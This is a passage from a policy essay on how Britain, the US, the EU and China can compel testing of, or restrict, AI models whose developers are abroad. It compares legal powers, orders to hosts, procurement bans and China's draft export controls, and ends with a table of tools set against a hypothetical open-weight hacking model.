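The institute could do nothing about this. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, it has no legal power to compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill. Its tests before release have found dozens of vulnerabilities, so the delay could have harmed other countries as well as Britain.

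The American aim was reasonable, but the two governments could have tested the model at the same time, as they did with Kimi K3. If American testers took the full 30 days that the June executive order allows and British testers then took two weeks, testing would take 44 days, and a developer in a hurry would probably release the model before it was finished.

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the companies nor the White House had confirmed this when Reuters asked. If the report is right, a decision in Washington restored British access, just as one had ended it.

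The episode shows that a cooperative developer can stop cooperating when its own government asks it to. The White House only made a request, but Anthropic had seen in June, when an export order took Fable 5 offline, that the government could also compel it. For part of that autumn, British testers could examine GLM-5.2, whose Chinese developer had published the weights, more freely than the newest model from Anthropic, an American company that had worked with them for years.

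### Whether Britain should compel access

In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British AI law, including the lack of any statutory power to access models, halt a deployment, or require stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. The committee noted that American and Chinese firms, which are outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models.

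Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory independent testing in December, arguing that acting alone could restrict British access to technology from overseas.

Britain has more power than either statement suggests. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there. Britain could also apply a rule to anyone who offers a model to British users, as the EU does. It could enforce the rule fairly easily against companies that earn money in Britain, but hardly at all against a Chinese laboratory that publishes its weights for free.

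Research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, cited by Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, bears on Reynolds's worry about access. It found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Even if the EU's stricter laws caused the whole four-point difference between Britain and the EU, they would have affected about one release in 25. That is a modest loss if testing finds serious flaws, but it would be a serious one if the missing release were the best tool for patching hospitals' software.

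The government has not rejected compulsion altogether. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that on October 19 the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to help it investigate security incidents involving AI, with details to follow in secondary legislation. Smith, who opposes the clause, says it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and impose sanctions if they refuse. A developer could fall under the clause if an energy company or data centre used its model.

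Basing jurisdiction on the energy company is clever, because the company is in Britain even if the developer is not. Smith's worry about broad powers and a rushed debate is reasonable. But if a developer outside Britain ignored the inspectors, ministers could tell the energy company to stop using the model.

### Testing the weights and regulating the hosts

Outsiders can test a model with open weights whether or not their country has jurisdiction over its developer. A bad result doesn't remove the model from use, but it gives regulators and customers a reason to act that doesn't depend on the developer's nationality.

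Most people who use a large open-weight model can't run it themselves, so they depend on a company that hosts it. The host often has local offices and customers, as Microsoft did when it began offering R1. A regulator with suitable powers could order the host to add filters, report abuse or stop offering the model. Filters are usually the better first step, because they keep a useful model available and the host can install them without the developer's help.

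Under guidelines the European Commission published in 2025, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from a model's release, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market counts as the model's provider and takes on a provider's duties. The Commission can then deal with that company instead of the developer. This is hard on a small company, which may not know how the developer trained the model.

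How well orders to hosts work depends on the authorities that issue them. National authorities in the EU will police many of the companies that use AI, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission about their single point of contact. Customers can also get around an order by moving to a host in another country within an afternoon, or by running a smaller version of the model on their own computers.

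### Bans on government purchases

A government can stop using a developer's product without having jurisdiction over the developer. NASA and the US Defense Department banned their employees from using DeepSeek's app, and Texas banned it on state devices. South Korean ministries also blocked it before the country's privacy regulator suspended downloads.

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees proposed a much wider ban, which would keep Chinese open-weight models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Their report also proposes building up American open models as a replacement. The report names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the American companies that have adopted Chinese models, and warns that removing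 the models later would take years.

The best argument for acting early is that the longer a company builds software around a model, the more it would have to rewrite and retest to remove it. A ban on using the model in federal contract work could also change private behaviour, because a supplier that wants federal business may find it simpler to use one approved model for all its customers.

An agency can't enforce such a ban unless suppliers disclose which model their product contains, and a supplier may not know which models its own suppliers use. The ban also sorts models by nationality, which is quick but gives little information about a particular model's faults. GLM-5.2 resisted all the known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried, and some American open models may do worse.

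A purchasing rule based on evaluation would be fairer and might produce more information. An agency could refuse any model, from any country, until an outside evaluator has published an evaluation of the version on offer. Developers or hosts that wanted the business would have a reason to help with the evaluation. The agency might still reject Chinese models for other reasons, such as the risk that the developer's government would interfere with later updates, but it would have to state those reasons.

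### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government can compel the developers in ways foreign regulators can't, because their offices, staff and servers are in China. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or APIs. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

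China's commerce ministry said that one aim of the draft is to prevent misuse. In principle, a licence is the only tool discussed here that could stop dangerous weights before anyone abroad downloads them. For example, officials could have asked for a test of GLM-5.3 during the two weeks when Z.ai held back the weights. They probably would not use the power this way, though. The draft is also part of a contest with the United States, and its simpler licensing for open-source exports suggests that Beijing still wants Chinese models to spread.

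The controls could make outside evaluation harder, because a developer might need a licence to send a foreign institute an unreleased model or a version without safeguards. China's 2021 Data Security Law already forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. A Chinese developer that doesn't answer a foreign regulator's questions may therefore be obeying its own government, much as Anthropic was in September.

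The draft could also make privacy problems harder to fix. European regulators objected to DeepSeek mainly because it sent users' data to China. The obvious remedy is for a Chinese developer to run its model on European servers, but that could count as deploying it overseas, which the draft would restrict for the listed technologies. The draft would not restrict the app that sends the data to China.

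### A model with open weights and no local office

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model that is good at hacking. The developer has no office, customers or representative in the country that wants to act, and doesn't answer letters.

| Tool | Effect on this model | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Information request or fine | None, unless the developer hopes to do business there | The model and every copy |
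| Required representative | None, if the developer appoints nobody | The model and every copy |
| App store removal | Stops new downloads of the developer's app | The website and the weights |
| Outside testing | Shows what the model can do, starting on the day of release | All use of the model |
| Order to local hosts | Adds filters or ends the hosted service | Foreign hosts and private copies |
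| Procurement ban | Keeps the model out of government work, if suppliers disclose it | Private use |
| Home country's export controls | Could prevent publication | Copies already published |

Tools that depend on the developer's cooperation do almost nothing. Those that depend on hosts, stores or buyers can greatly reduce ordinary use, but they do little to stop a skilled attacker who has a private copy of the model.

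A government that waits for the developer to reply before it starts testing loses the only days when few people have the model. It would do better to download the weights immediately, write to the developer the same day, and give the first test results to hosts and infrastructure operators, who can add filters or patch their systems even if the developer never replies.
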